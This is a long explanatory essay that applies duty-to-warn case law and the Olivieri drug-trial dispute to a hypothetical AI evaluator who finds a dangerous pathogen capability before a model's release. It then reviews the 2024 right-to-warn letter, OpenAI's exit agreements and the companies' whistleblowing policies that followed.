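*The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) lists 34 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 23 by statute and 11 through court decisions. Another ten states and the District of Columbia permit a therapist to break confidentiality over a threat but do not require it. Six states offer no guidance. A 2002 survey counted only 27 states with a mandatory duty and 13 with no guidance, mainly because it classified some states differently. In Alabama and Georgia, for example, courts had only indicated that they would follow *Tarasoff* if a suitable case arose.

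Mandatory and permissive rules both generally protect a therapist who warns from a claim for breach of confidence. They differ when a therapist says nothing and the patient hurts someone. In a mandatory state, the victim's family can sue the therapist for failing to carry out the duty. In a permissive state, the therapist has a better but incomplete defence, because courts may still find a duty outside the statute. Johnson and colleagues point out that in the six states with no rule, the therapist could face a lawsuit either way, from the patient for speaking or from the victim for staying silent.

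Even a clear statute does not always settle a therapist's duty. Arizona's Supreme Court ruled that the state's statute could not shield therapists from damages, because that would violate the state constitution. Utah's Supreme Court extended liability to threats that therapists should have known about, although the statute covered only threats they knew about. Lawyers can also disagree about how to classify a state's rule. Mondaq's *Tarasoff, Obsessive Compulsive Disorder, and the Duty to Warn* (2025) describes Connecticut as requiring disclosure of an imminent risk to an identifiable person, while Johnson and colleagues classify it as a permissive state.

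Two national rules for other professionals also allow disclosure without requiring it, and they cover a wider range of dangers. One is the federal health privacy rule, issued under the HIPAA statute, which normally forbids hospitals, doctors and insurers to share a patient's information without permission. An exception, 45 CFR 164.512(j), lets them disclose information if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, which can include its target. The disclosure must also be consistent with other applicable law.

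Rule 1.6(b)(1) of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* permits a lawyer to disclose a client's confidential information to the extent the lawyer reasonably believes necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The harm need not be imminent, and the client need not have threatened anyone. The association's commentary gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The model rule has no force until a state adopts it, and some states have adopted versions that require disclosure.

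Neither exception depends on an identifiable victim, so the wording of either would fit the pathogen finding much better than section 43.92 would, although an AI evaluator is not normally a health care provider or the developer's lawyer. It makes some sense that the broader rules permit disclosure rather than require it. A duty to prevent any serious harm to anyone would be very hard to define, and a professional could breach it without realising that it applied.

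### Did patients stop talking?

Clark predicted that patients would become less open and that violence would increase. Edwards's 2011 doctoral dissertation in economics, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, summarises the early evidence on openness, which comes from surveys of therapists. In Wise's 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey by Rosenhan and colleagues, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. A 1984 study by Givelber, Bowers and Blitch found that 86% of psychologists knew about the *Tarasoff* rule, and that psychologists were 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital involuntarily than before the ruling. The increase in commitments fits Clark's fear that therapists would protect themselves by confining people.

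These surveys recorded what therapists thought their patients were doing. As Edwards notes, therapists also had a reason to exaggerate the harm, because they wanted to be rid of the liability. The increase from 25% to 60% does not show a trend, since the surveys measured different things. Three-quarters of the therapists in the 1978 survey did not report the increased reluctance that Clark expected.

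The therapist's own behaviour may matter as much as the patient's. A commentary in MDedge on New York's reporting law suggests that therapists may avoid asking about violence for fear of discovering something they would have to report. How a therapist gives a warning also seems to matter. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists reported that warnings they had discussed with the patient beforehand helped the relationship or had no effect on it, while warnings that surprised the patient damaged it. This evidence again comes from therapists, who may have found it easier to discuss a warning with their more cooperative patients.

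### Did violence increase?

Edwards (2014) tested the second prediction in *Doing Their Duty* and found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 5%, or about 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people. If that is right, these laws have caused more deaths than they have prevented.

According to the 2011 version of the study, Edwards used death-certificate data from 1981 to 2003 and classified each state in each year as having a mandatory duty to warn, permission to warn or no law. States adopted their laws at different times, so he could compare changes in a state that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. He allowed for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and separate trends within each state. He also controlled for factors such as unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and crack cocaine use.

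He then repeated the analysis using police data that excluded killings by strangers, since a therapist can warn only an identifiable victim. The table gives his results when he counted each law from its first full year. Brackets show approximate 95% ranges, calculated from his standard errors.

| Type of law | Change in all homicides | Change in homicides not committed by strangers |
|---|---|---|
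| Mandatory duty | +5% (1% to 9%) | +10% (2% to 18%) |
| Permission only | +1% (−9% to 13%) | +2% (−17% to 26%) |

Clark's theory would predict the larger effect on killings by people the victim knew. Edwards also found that homicides did not start rising before the laws took effect, and that the laws had no consistent relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery. These findings make it less likely that he was only measuring a general rise in crime.

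Still, the effect seems implausibly large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, the laws would have had to increase that group's killings by half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards replies that the relevant group may be larger, because the laws may also have affected people they deterred from treatment. But he had no data on who sought therapy, what patients told their therapists or how many warnings therapists gave, so he could not check whether the laws worked in the way he proposed.

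Some of the detailed results are also odd. In the four states where courts had only signalled that they would probably adopt the duty, Edwards's estimates show a decrease of around 16% to 18% in homicides not committed by strangers. Four states are too few to support a firm conclusion, but it is hard to see why a probable duty would reduce homicides if a definite one increases them. The check on manslaughter is unusable in the 2011 version because its table repeats nearly all the figures from the main homicide table. The headline result also changed between drafts. Behar (2010), in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, a blog post about a January 2010 draft, gave a figure almost twice as high as the published one.

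California does not contribute to the main estimate because its duty dates from 1976 and the data begin in 1981. The study therefore cannot show what happened in the state where the court and the dissenters disagreed.

Edwards recommends that states replace mandatory duties with permissions or with no duty at all. His results give only weak support for choosing permissions, because the range for permissive laws includes both a substantial fall in homicides and an increase larger than the one he found for mandatory laws. Nobody appears to have published a replication in the twelve years since the article came out. Many states have changed their laws since his data end, and a new study could use those changes.

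A duty aimed at identifiable victims may do little to prevent the largest attacks. *Mass Shootings* (2021), a law review article, expresses doubt that such a duty would prevent even a majority of episodes of mass violence.

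## Does the exception reach an expert hired by the party being assessed?

The therapist in a *Tarasoff* case learns of the danger while treating the patient. An AI evaluator is more like an expert hired by one side to write a report, who then finds something that side would rather keep quiet. Courts in England and Canada have each decided such a case, and both let the expert disclose it. A third dispute, over a Canadian drug trial, looks more like an evaluation agreement because it involved a company's confidentiality clause, but inquiries rather than courts judged who had behaved properly.

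### A psychiatrist who reported against his own client

*W v. Egdell*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1989, concerned a man known only as W, who had shot seven people, killing five, and thrown home-made bombs from his car. Doctors diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and a court sent him to a secure hospital with no release date.

About ten years later, W's hospital doctor supported moving him to a less secure unit, a first step towards release. The Home Secretary, the minister who had to approve the move, refused. W decided to apply to a tribunal, and in July 1987 his solicitors hired an independent psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to write a report for it.

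Egdell's report recommended against a transfer until someone had looked into W's lifelong hobby of making "fireworks", which turned out to be steel pipes packed with chemicals. W had told Egdell about the hobby, which had begun in childhood, long before the illness, and Egdell thought the hospital had missed its significance. W's solicitors withdrew the application and told Egdell that they would keep his report in their files and show it to nobody.

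Egdell had already phoned the hospital's acting medical director, who had suggested asking the solicitors for their consent. When they refused, he sent the hospital the whole report. He then pressed the hospital to pass a copy to the Home Office, and it did after he warned that he would otherwise send one himself. W sued him for breach of confidence.

All three appeal judges ruled for Egdell. Lord Justice Bingham held that a psychiatrist may take reasonable steps to inform the responsible authorities if he fears, on sound professional judgment, that they will decide on release with inadequate information and a real risk of danger to the public. The trial judge had spoken of a duty to the public that would require disclosure, but Bingham only permitted it, writing that the psychiatrist "is entitled" to disclose.

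The trial judge had also treated W's wish for secrecy as a private interest, which made it easy to outweigh. The appeal judges disagreed, because the public benefits when professionals keep confidences. Bingham added that the court, not the doctor, decides whether a disclosure broke the contract, though it will give weight to a professional's considered judgment. So an expert who acts as Egdell did finds out only afterwards whether the disclosure was lawful.

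W's barrister proposed a stricter test, requiring a "real, immediate and serious" risk that disclosure would substantially reduce. He pointed out that the Home Office would not consider a transfer for about 18 months, and that doctors would test W again before anyone released him. Bingham was not persuaded. He wrote that Egdell "had to act when he did or not at all", because a transfer was probably only a matter of time and the later tests would not have looked at the explosives.

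The judges limited who could receive the report. Egdell could not have sold it to a newspaper or gossiped about W with friends. The judges were less strict about how much of it he could send. The barrister argued that Egdell should have passed on only the crucial paragraph, but Bingham replied that nobody can evaluate an opinion without the facts behind it.

Bingham also explained why it matters who commissions an expert. If a bidder sends accountants to inspect the books of a company it may buy, they can report to the bidder, even though the company let them in. Egdell's case was harder because W had hired him. Most AI evaluators are in Egdell's position, since the developer invites them and sets the terms. An evaluator sent by a regulator would be more like the accountants, and would hardly need an exception to report to the regulator.

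### A danger covered by legal privilege

The Canadian case involved a stronger promise of secrecy. In 1996 prosecutors in Vancouver charged a man, whom the courts called James Jones, with a violent sexual assault on a prostitute. His lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, "Dr Smith", for help with the defence, and assured Jones that solicitor-client privilege covered whatever he said. Jones told Smith he had meant to kill the woman as a "trial run" and then to kill others. He had prepared his basement, scheduled his holiday around the crime and planned how to dispose of the body.

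The next day Smith told the lawyer that Jones would more likely than not act on his fantasies unless he received treatment. The lawyer did not use Smith's opinion, and Jones pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. In November 1997 Smith learned that the sentencing judge would never hear about his concerns. Instead of going to the police, he asked a court to declare that he was entitled to disclose them. The court heard the case in private, sealed the file and gave both men pseudonyms.

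That judge went further than Smith had asked and ordered him to tell the police and the prosecution. The province's appeal court replaced the order with permission to tell them, on the technical ground that a judge could not impose a duty in this kind of proceeding. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the permission by six votes to three in *Jones v. Smith* (1999), better known as *Smith v. Jones*.

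Justice Cory, writing for the majority, held that privilege is set aside when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of death or serious bodily harm. Lawyers summarise the three factors as clarity, seriousness and imminence. Their weight varies from case to case, and the expert may disclose only what is necessary to protect the public. Cory suggested that the expert might notify the potential victim, the police, the prosecutor or the court, depending on the circumstances. Alexi's *Can solicitor-client privilege be set aside in the interest of public safety?* includes an extract showing that Ontario's courts were still using the three factors in 2020.

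The dissenters agreed that Smith should be able to warn the authorities. But Justice Major would have let him pass on only his opinion, not what Jones had told him about the crime, because the law should not use an accused person's own words against him. Major also predicted that defence lawyers would stop sending dangerous clients to psychiatrists before trial, leaving those clients untreated. In *Secrets and Lives*, a commentary on the decision, the law professor Renke objected that Major had no evidence for this prediction. He also thought that an opinion without its grounds amounts to "trust me", and would leave clients unprotected against experts who had no good grounds.

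Renke was almost as critical of the majority. Cory wrote in some places that privilege "may" be set aside and in others that it "must" be, so the decision never settled whether an expert in Smith's position has to speak. The evidence of imminence was also thin. Jones had attacked no one during about a year on bail, and Smith had waited more than three months before contacting the lawyer again. Cory was satisfied with "some evidence", a standard Renke considered far too low.

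Smith protected himself against a lawsuit by going to court first, but he did much less for the women at risk. The final ruling came about 16 months after he applied. Jones was in custody for much of that time, but only because the courts made it a condition of letting him appeal. Cory acknowledged that there may not always be time to go to court first. A later Canadian ruling, excerpted in Alexi's *The police are not always required to respond to a crime*, took this to mean that an expert might go straight to the police if the danger is immediate and serious.

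The court in *Smith v. Jones* reasoned that because solicitor-client privilege is the strongest privilege Canadian courts recognise, an exception to it must also apply to every other privilege and to all "duties of confidentiality". An Ontario judge relied on this passage in 2005, according to Alexi's *What is the legal test for establishing litigation privilege?*. The passage could matter a good deal to evaluators because, read literally, it covers a confidentiality agreement between two companies. But the parties had argued only about solicitor-client privilege, so the court heard no argument for keeping commercial secrets.

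### A drug company's confidentiality clause

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing the drug deferiprone on patients with thalassemia. These patients depend on blood transfusions, but the iron from the transfusions builds up and damages major organs. Deferiprone was supposed to remove the iron and be less onerous for patients than the standard treatment. The manufacturer, Apotex, sponsored two trials. In the 1993 contract for one of them, Olivieri and her co-investigator, Gideon Koren, gave Apotex control over what they could communicate until a year after the trial ended. The University of Toronto's rules allowed this.

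In early 1996 Olivieri noticed that the drug seemed to be losing its effect. *The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, states that she found this in data from the other trial, whose contract had no confidentiality clause. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients, and she submitted new consent forms on 20 May. Four days later Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else.

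According to the inquiry, Apotex maintained that this was a scientific disagreement. It disputed both the risk and the need to mention it, and wrote that it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients." Apotex had some reason to worry, since a false alarm could scare patients away from a drug that was helping them. But it also had a product to license, and it pressed its case with legal threats as well as data.

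In February 1997 Olivieri found what looked like a more serious risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. Despite further warnings from Apotex, she promptly told her patients and the regulators, and began moving the patients back to the standard treatment.

The scientific argument continued for years. Koren had repeatedly told Olivieri that he agreed with her about the first risk, but he later published analyses finding the drug effective and safe, without disclosing that Apotex was funding him. Apotex accused Olivieri of breaking the trial protocols, and called the liver biopsies behind both of her findings needless and risky. In 1999 it obtained a restricted European licence for the drug, which Olivieri challenged in court. CAUT's inquiry concluded that patients had a right to be told about the risks, regardless of who turned out to be correct about the drug. An investigator who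 reasonably believes she has found a risk has to tell the participants, because otherwise their consent to continue is not informed.

The inquiries into Olivieri's conduct reached opposite conclusions. A 1998 review that the hospital commissioned from Arnold Naimark found that she had failed to report the liver risk to the ethics board in time. The CAUT inquiry later found that she had no such obligation, because Apotex had already ended the trials by then and the board no longer had authority over the patients. It faulted Apotex for trying to stop her from informing people, and the hospital and university for giving her no effective support. It also found that she and Koren should have refused to sign the 1993 clause as it stood.

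CAUT, as an association of university teachers, was likely to sympathise with a professor in a dispute with a company, even though its inquiry committee was unpaid and had insisted on safeguards for its independence. The December 2001 decision of Ontario's medical regulator is therefore better evidence. Relying on a panel of outside experts, the regulator decided that no action against Olivieri was warranted. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002), written by the CAUT inquiry's three members, reported that the regulator also approved of her "staged disclosure", in which she told different people at different times according to what they needed to know. Naimark and his colleagues continued to defend much of their review.

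The university had a conflict of interest throughout, because it was negotiating a donation from Apotex. In spring 1998 the two sides agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and another $10 million for its teaching hospitals. An evaluation organisation that needs a developer's goodwill to test its next model could find it just as awkward to defend an employee. Koren, one of Olivieri's opponents, sent anonymous letters disparaging her and three of her supporters, and admitted it only after they obtained DNA evidence.

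### Is the danger clear?

For the employee with the pathogen finding, the difficulties under *Smith v. Jones* begin with clarity.

Smith could point to a particular man and the women he was likely to attack, but the employee can't identify an attacker or a victim. Cory thought that a threat against everyone in a city might be too vague to override privilege. Renke replied that a whole province would not be too large a target if the person making the threat had access to biological weapons. That example resembles the pathogen finding, except that it involves a known person who already has the weapon. The employee is worried about someone who may not exist, and who would have to want to cause an epidemic, get past the model's safeguards and then succeed in the laboratory. The developer itself intends no harm.

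*W v. Egdell* fits the hypothetical case better. Nobody could have named W's next victim, and Egdell mainly feared that officials would decide W's future without knowing an important fact. The employee has a similar fear. But the Home Secretary lacked Egdell's report and had the power to keep W in hospital, whereas the developer already has the finding and decides for itself whether to release. A government testing institute that received the finding might be unable to stop the release.

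This matters because a disclosure has to achieve something to be justified. Major made this point in his dissent, and Renke argued that the recipient must be able to reduce the risk. An institute could repeat the test and press the developer in private, which may be enough if the developer is acting in good faith. If the developer is not, the case for telling the institute is weaker than Egdell's case for telling the hospital.

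### How often would the alarm be false?

Renke complained that Cory had left probability out of his list of factors. This is a large gap for an AI evaluator, because a test can be right most of the time even when most of its alarms are false.

In an invented example, evaluators test 1,000 models, 20 of which would give dangerous help. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. It therefore raises 18 correct alarms (90% of 20) and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so about 73% of the 67 alarms are false, even though the test classifies about 95% of the models correctly.

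The next table shows how the result changes if dangerous models are more common, or if evaluators count an alarm only when a second test with the same error rates confirms it.

| Assumption | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dangerous models in 1,000, one test | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 200 dangerous models in 1,000, one test | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 20 dangerous models in 1,000, two tests agree | 16.2 | 2.5 | 13% |

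How seriously to take an alarm therefore depends on how common dangerous models are. Among the most capable new models the share could be far higher than 2%, and it presumably rises as models improve, so an evaluator who relies on last year's share will dismiss alarms too readily. A second test also helps less when it is likely to repeat the first one's error, as when both use the same questions or both examine a version that the developer has since changed.

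In the ten days before release, the employee's most useful step may be to have another organisation run a different test, although even asking for one could breach terms like OpenAI's.

A 73% chance of a false alarm does not justify silence, because there is still a 27% chance that the developer is about to release a dangerous model, and a confidential call to a government institute does little harm if the alarm is false. Public accusations would do much more harm, since nearly three in four would be wrong. The courts have never demanded near-certainty. Renke notes that psychiatrists predict dangerousness no more accurately than lay people, and judges in both countries still let them speak.

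### Is it serious, and is it imminent?

The pathogen finding easily meets the seriousness requirement, since *Smith v. Jones* requires only a risk of death or serious injury, and an engineered outbreak could kill a great many people. Renke accepts that grave harm can justify drastic action even when its probability is low, but he also warns against letting fear of the consequences override the confidentiality of a client who poses a negligible risk. Even a tiny probability, multiplied by the deaths in a pandemic, gives a result that looks large, so an evaluator who reasoned only in this way could justify disclosing almost any worrying result in biology.

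A court would do better to consider how much danger the release would add. If a novice could get the same help from textbooks or models already on the market, withholding this one would prevent very little harm. The employee's test may not have measured how much more the model helps than those sources do.

The employee has a good argument on imminence. The release is ten days away, although an attack might take months or years to prepare and might never come. Cory allowed that a danger several years away can qualify if it is serious and definite enough. Bingham's reasoning about W supports the employee more directly. Egdell's disclosure was urgent because officials might soon make their decision without his report.

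The urgency of the release date depends on the kind of release. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model a week later. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, people can copy them and nobody can recall them. The employee would then be in much the same position as Egdell, whose warning could help only if it came in time.

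### What the psychiatrists did not have to worry about

Publicising the pathogen finding could help an attacker, whereas Smith did not teach anyone else how to kill when he told a court about Jones. This risk is a stronger reason to restrict the recipients than either court had. It also makes Major's idea of disclosing the opinion without the evidence more attractive than it was in *Smith v. Jones*, at least for disclosure to the public. A government institute with secure facilities, however, would need the transcript, for the reason Bingham gave about judging an opinion without its facts.

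Olivieri's disclosure was useful partly because the people she told could act on it. A patient who learned that deferiprone might be failing could go back to the standard treatment. An ordinary person who hears that a model might help someone make a pathogen can do very little to protect themselves, beyond calling on the developer or the government to act. The CAUT inquiry's reasoning was based on informed consent, which also doesn't apply well here, because members of the public never agreed to take part in a trial of the model and so have no consent to withdraw.

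The doctors also had professional bodies to guide and support them. The Court of Appeal consulted the General Medical Council's written guidance on when a doctor may break a confidence. That guidance also advised doctors in doubt to ask a medical defence society. Such a society gave Olivieri legal support during the first two years of her dispute, and a licensing body with an expert panel eventually cleared her. AI evaluators have no licensing body and no settled code of conduct. A court deciding whether the employee had shown sound professional judgment would probably have to choose between the employee's experts and the developer's.

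Developers can also refuse or limit an assessment more easily than patients can. W's barrister argued that patients would stop confiding in independent psychiatrists if those psychiatrists could report them. Bingham gave this argument only some weight, because a patient who wants a psychiatrist's support has little choice but to be frank. A developer that tests its models voluntarily can release a model without anyone's support, so it could respond to a broad exception by inviting fewer evaluators or showing them less. No one has measured how developers would react, but the barrister's prediction seems more plausible here than it did in W's case. It is somewhat weaker where the law requires an audit, as Illinois law will from 2028.

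### What a court would have to decide first

None of these cases binds an AI evaluator. *W v. Egdell* is English law and *Smith v. Jones* is Canadian law, and both concern the secrets of individual patients. An American court could find them persuasive or ignore them. The Olivieri inquiries created no legal rule, but they helped change practice. In 2001 the University of Toronto announced that it and its hospitals would no longer allow confidentiality clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks to patients.

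Before considering clarity, seriousness or imminence, a court would have to settle which country's or state's law governs the evaluation agreement, and whether that law has a public-safety exception that can override a commercial contract. The employee could cite the Canadian passage about all duties of confidentiality, as well as Bingham, who treated Egdell's disclosure as a possible breach of contract and still allowed it. The developer could reply that W and Jones were individuals confiding in a doctor, whereas an evaluation organisation is a business that knowingly accepted the terms and could have asked for an exception. The court would also have to determine what the employee had personally promised, and to whom, since the agreement may be only between the developer and the organisation.

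Even if the employee won on all of this, they would gain only permission to speak. A legal duty to warn would be harder to establish, because *Tarasoff* rested on the therapist's special relationship with the dangerous person. The employee has no relationship with whoever might misuse the model, or with the people that person might harm.

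## What did the right-to-warn campaign ask for, and what followed?

The employee in the hypothetical case would find out only after making the disclosure whether a court would excuse it. In 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees tried to reduce this kind of uncertainty by asking the companies to promise not to punish staff who warned about dangers. The campaign grew out of a dispute over what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

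### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's staff receive much of their pay as equity, a financial stake that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. When people left, the company asked them to sign an agreement never to disparage it. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity or the ability to sell it. The agreement, quoted in part in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, required signers to keep its terms secret "now and forever" and made them liable for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for contentment.

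The post interpreted the agreement as prohibiting anything that might harm OpenAI's finances or reputation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause on "interference" was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and its writers conceded that he might be right. But the same clause banned disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which could include an honest warning about a dangerous model.

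Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that he disclosed his refusal in a LessWrong comment on 11 May. The equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. He noted that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but not reveal what he had seen there.

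On 17 May, Vox published the journalist Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from it, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

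OpenAI also told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. If so, the threat had worked even though the company never carried it out. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, based on an incomplete list of former staff and not a count of signatures. Only five had publicly reported being released by then. One of them explained in the comments that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on disclosing that it had existed, so this person had to ask the company for permission to mention it.

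Some of the former employees later worked in AI evaluation, including in senior positions at Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. Those who compiled the list did not know which of them had signed the agreement, and removed several names after people wrote in to say they had not. Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research, had signed it and had recently been released from it. Barnes wrote that the clause probably had some effect, but mostly because Barnes wanted to be known for keeping agreements, so that developers would trust METR with confidential information. Barnes added that the possible financial penalty had never been a consideration.

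Barnes thought that other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything a person learned on the inside. Companies also have informal power, since they can become less interested in working with a critic, enforce confidentiality rules against them more strictly, or fire the critic's colleagues and collaborators. Researchers also tend to want a reputation as neutral experts. This is one person's account, but Barnes had signed the agreement and gone on to evaluate OpenAI's models. It suggests that the most important restriction was still in place after OpenAI dropped the most outrageous one in May.

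### The letter of June 2024

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised an open letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 4 June with 13 signatories. Four were current OpenAI employees, who all signed anonymously, and seven were former employees, two of whom also signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

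The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems and the weakness of their safeguards, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments supervised the companies properly, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from complaining to anyone except their company.

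The campaigners thought ordinary whistleblower protections would not help much, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". In the pathogen case, if no law prohibits releasing a model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen, someone who reports the planned release may not be reporting a crime, even if the release would endanger many people.

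The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Under the second, it would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the third, employees could raise concerns with the same bodies or the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

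The fourth and most radical principle asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

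This condition pushes companies to build a good internal process, since a company without one loses its best argument against public disclosure. But the signatories did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed, and they set no deadline for a reply. If a board promises to consider a concern at its next meeting and the company releases the model before then, it is unclear whether the board has failed to act. Ten days before the release, an employee and a company could easily disagree about whether the employee had waited long enough.

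The principles also set no threshold for how serious or likely a danger must be. Dr Egdell and Dr Smith each had to show a court that a patient posed a real danger of violence, but the fourth principle would apply to any confidential information that was "risk-related".

### Would it cover an outside evaluator?

The second, third and fourth principles refer only to "current and former employees", which in context clearly means employees of AI companies. This excludes evaluators employed by METR or Apollo Research. A developer that adopted all four principles word for word could still retaliate against an outside evaluator who published the pathogen finding, or against the evaluator's employer, without breaking its commitments.

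The first principle is broader. It covers "any agreement" that prohibits criticism over risks and does not specify the other party, so read literally, it includes a contract with an evaluation organisation. Its reference to vested benefits suggests that it was written with staff in mind. Even if it does cover evaluators, it would protect one who called a developer reckless, but not one who revealed a confidential test result to explain why.

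Under the second principle, evaluators are the obvious candidates for the "independent organization with relevant expertise" that would receive anonymous reports. The campaign saw them mainly as people employees could turn to, and it did not consider what they should do about a danger they found themselves. This omission is understandable, because the signatories were employees writing about their own situation and outside testers had much less access in 2024 than they do now. A version for evaluators would have to bind both the evaluation organisation, which can dismiss its employee, and the developer, which can stop working with the organisation.

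### Replies and objections

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. According to AIWI, the hotline had existed for about two months and the committee for about a week. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

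A hotline is useful but meets only part of the second principle. The signatories wanted employees to be able to raise concerns with the company, regulators and an independent body, with anonymity that employees could verify. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders could not easily judge how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments while it was under such commercial pressure to move quickly. Hilton credited the company with releasing former employees, but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" for disclosing anything, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

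The risk to trade secrets gives a company a better reason to resist the fourth principle than having a hotline does. The principle applies to confidential information in general and does not repeat the third principle's exception for trade secrets. An employee who believed that a new training method made models deceptive could publish the method, and a rival could copy it. Even if the employee was wrong about the deception, the company could not make the method secret again. A commenter on the LessWrong post about exit agreements supported contracts that stop people from spreading insights into how to build more capable AI, but not contracts that stop them from criticising AI companies. That distinction is reasonable, but the two categories overlap when the insight is also the evidence for the criticism.

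Another problem is that the request covers too broad a range of risks. The signatories' list includes the entrenchment of existing inequalities, misinformation and human extinction. It makes sense to tolerate a leak of confidential documents to prevent a pandemic, but it is much harder to justify one because an employee thinks a product will worsen inequality. A company might have accepted a narrower promise, limited to death or serious injury on a large scale, which would still have covered the pathogen finding.

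Barnes supported the letter's requests as a reasonable start, and also liked a proposal that would reveal much less. Under the proposal, a company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development once a model reached some level of ability. Employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display next to the statement. Readers would learn that someone inside disputed the claim without seeing any confidential evidence, but they would have little way to tell a well-founded objection from a mistaken one.

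### What the companies changed

Whistleblowers from OpenAI took their case to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in July 2024. They alleged that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal whistleblower law by prohibiting employees from warning regulators about serious AI risks. According to AIWI, the SEC has not disclosed any action on the complaint.

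Five senators wrote to Altman the same month, and Senator Schatz's office published the letter. The senators noted that OpenAI's supplier code of conduct requires suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices. OpenAI's standard testing contract calls the evaluator the "Supplier", so the code may apply to testers too. If it does, an evaluation organisation must give its own staff a safe way to report concerns, but the code would not require OpenAI to allow those concerns to be disclosed.

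Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also asked OpenAI for details of its whistleblower and conflict-of-interest protections to help them judge whether the federal government should intervene. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The affair influenced several whistleblower bills, some of which became law.

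OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, saying it had long had such a policy, and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI's preliminary evaluation found significant problems with it. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and the company does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to withhold an investigation's findings from an employee who later sues. AIWI also found it unclear how independent complaint handlers are of OpenAI's lawyers, HR department and executives.

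As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had described its own and promised to publish it. In June 2024, Anthropic had removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce existing terms against people raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute now grades companies on whether they make clear that such agreements cannot restrict safety whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had not disclosed any such protection.

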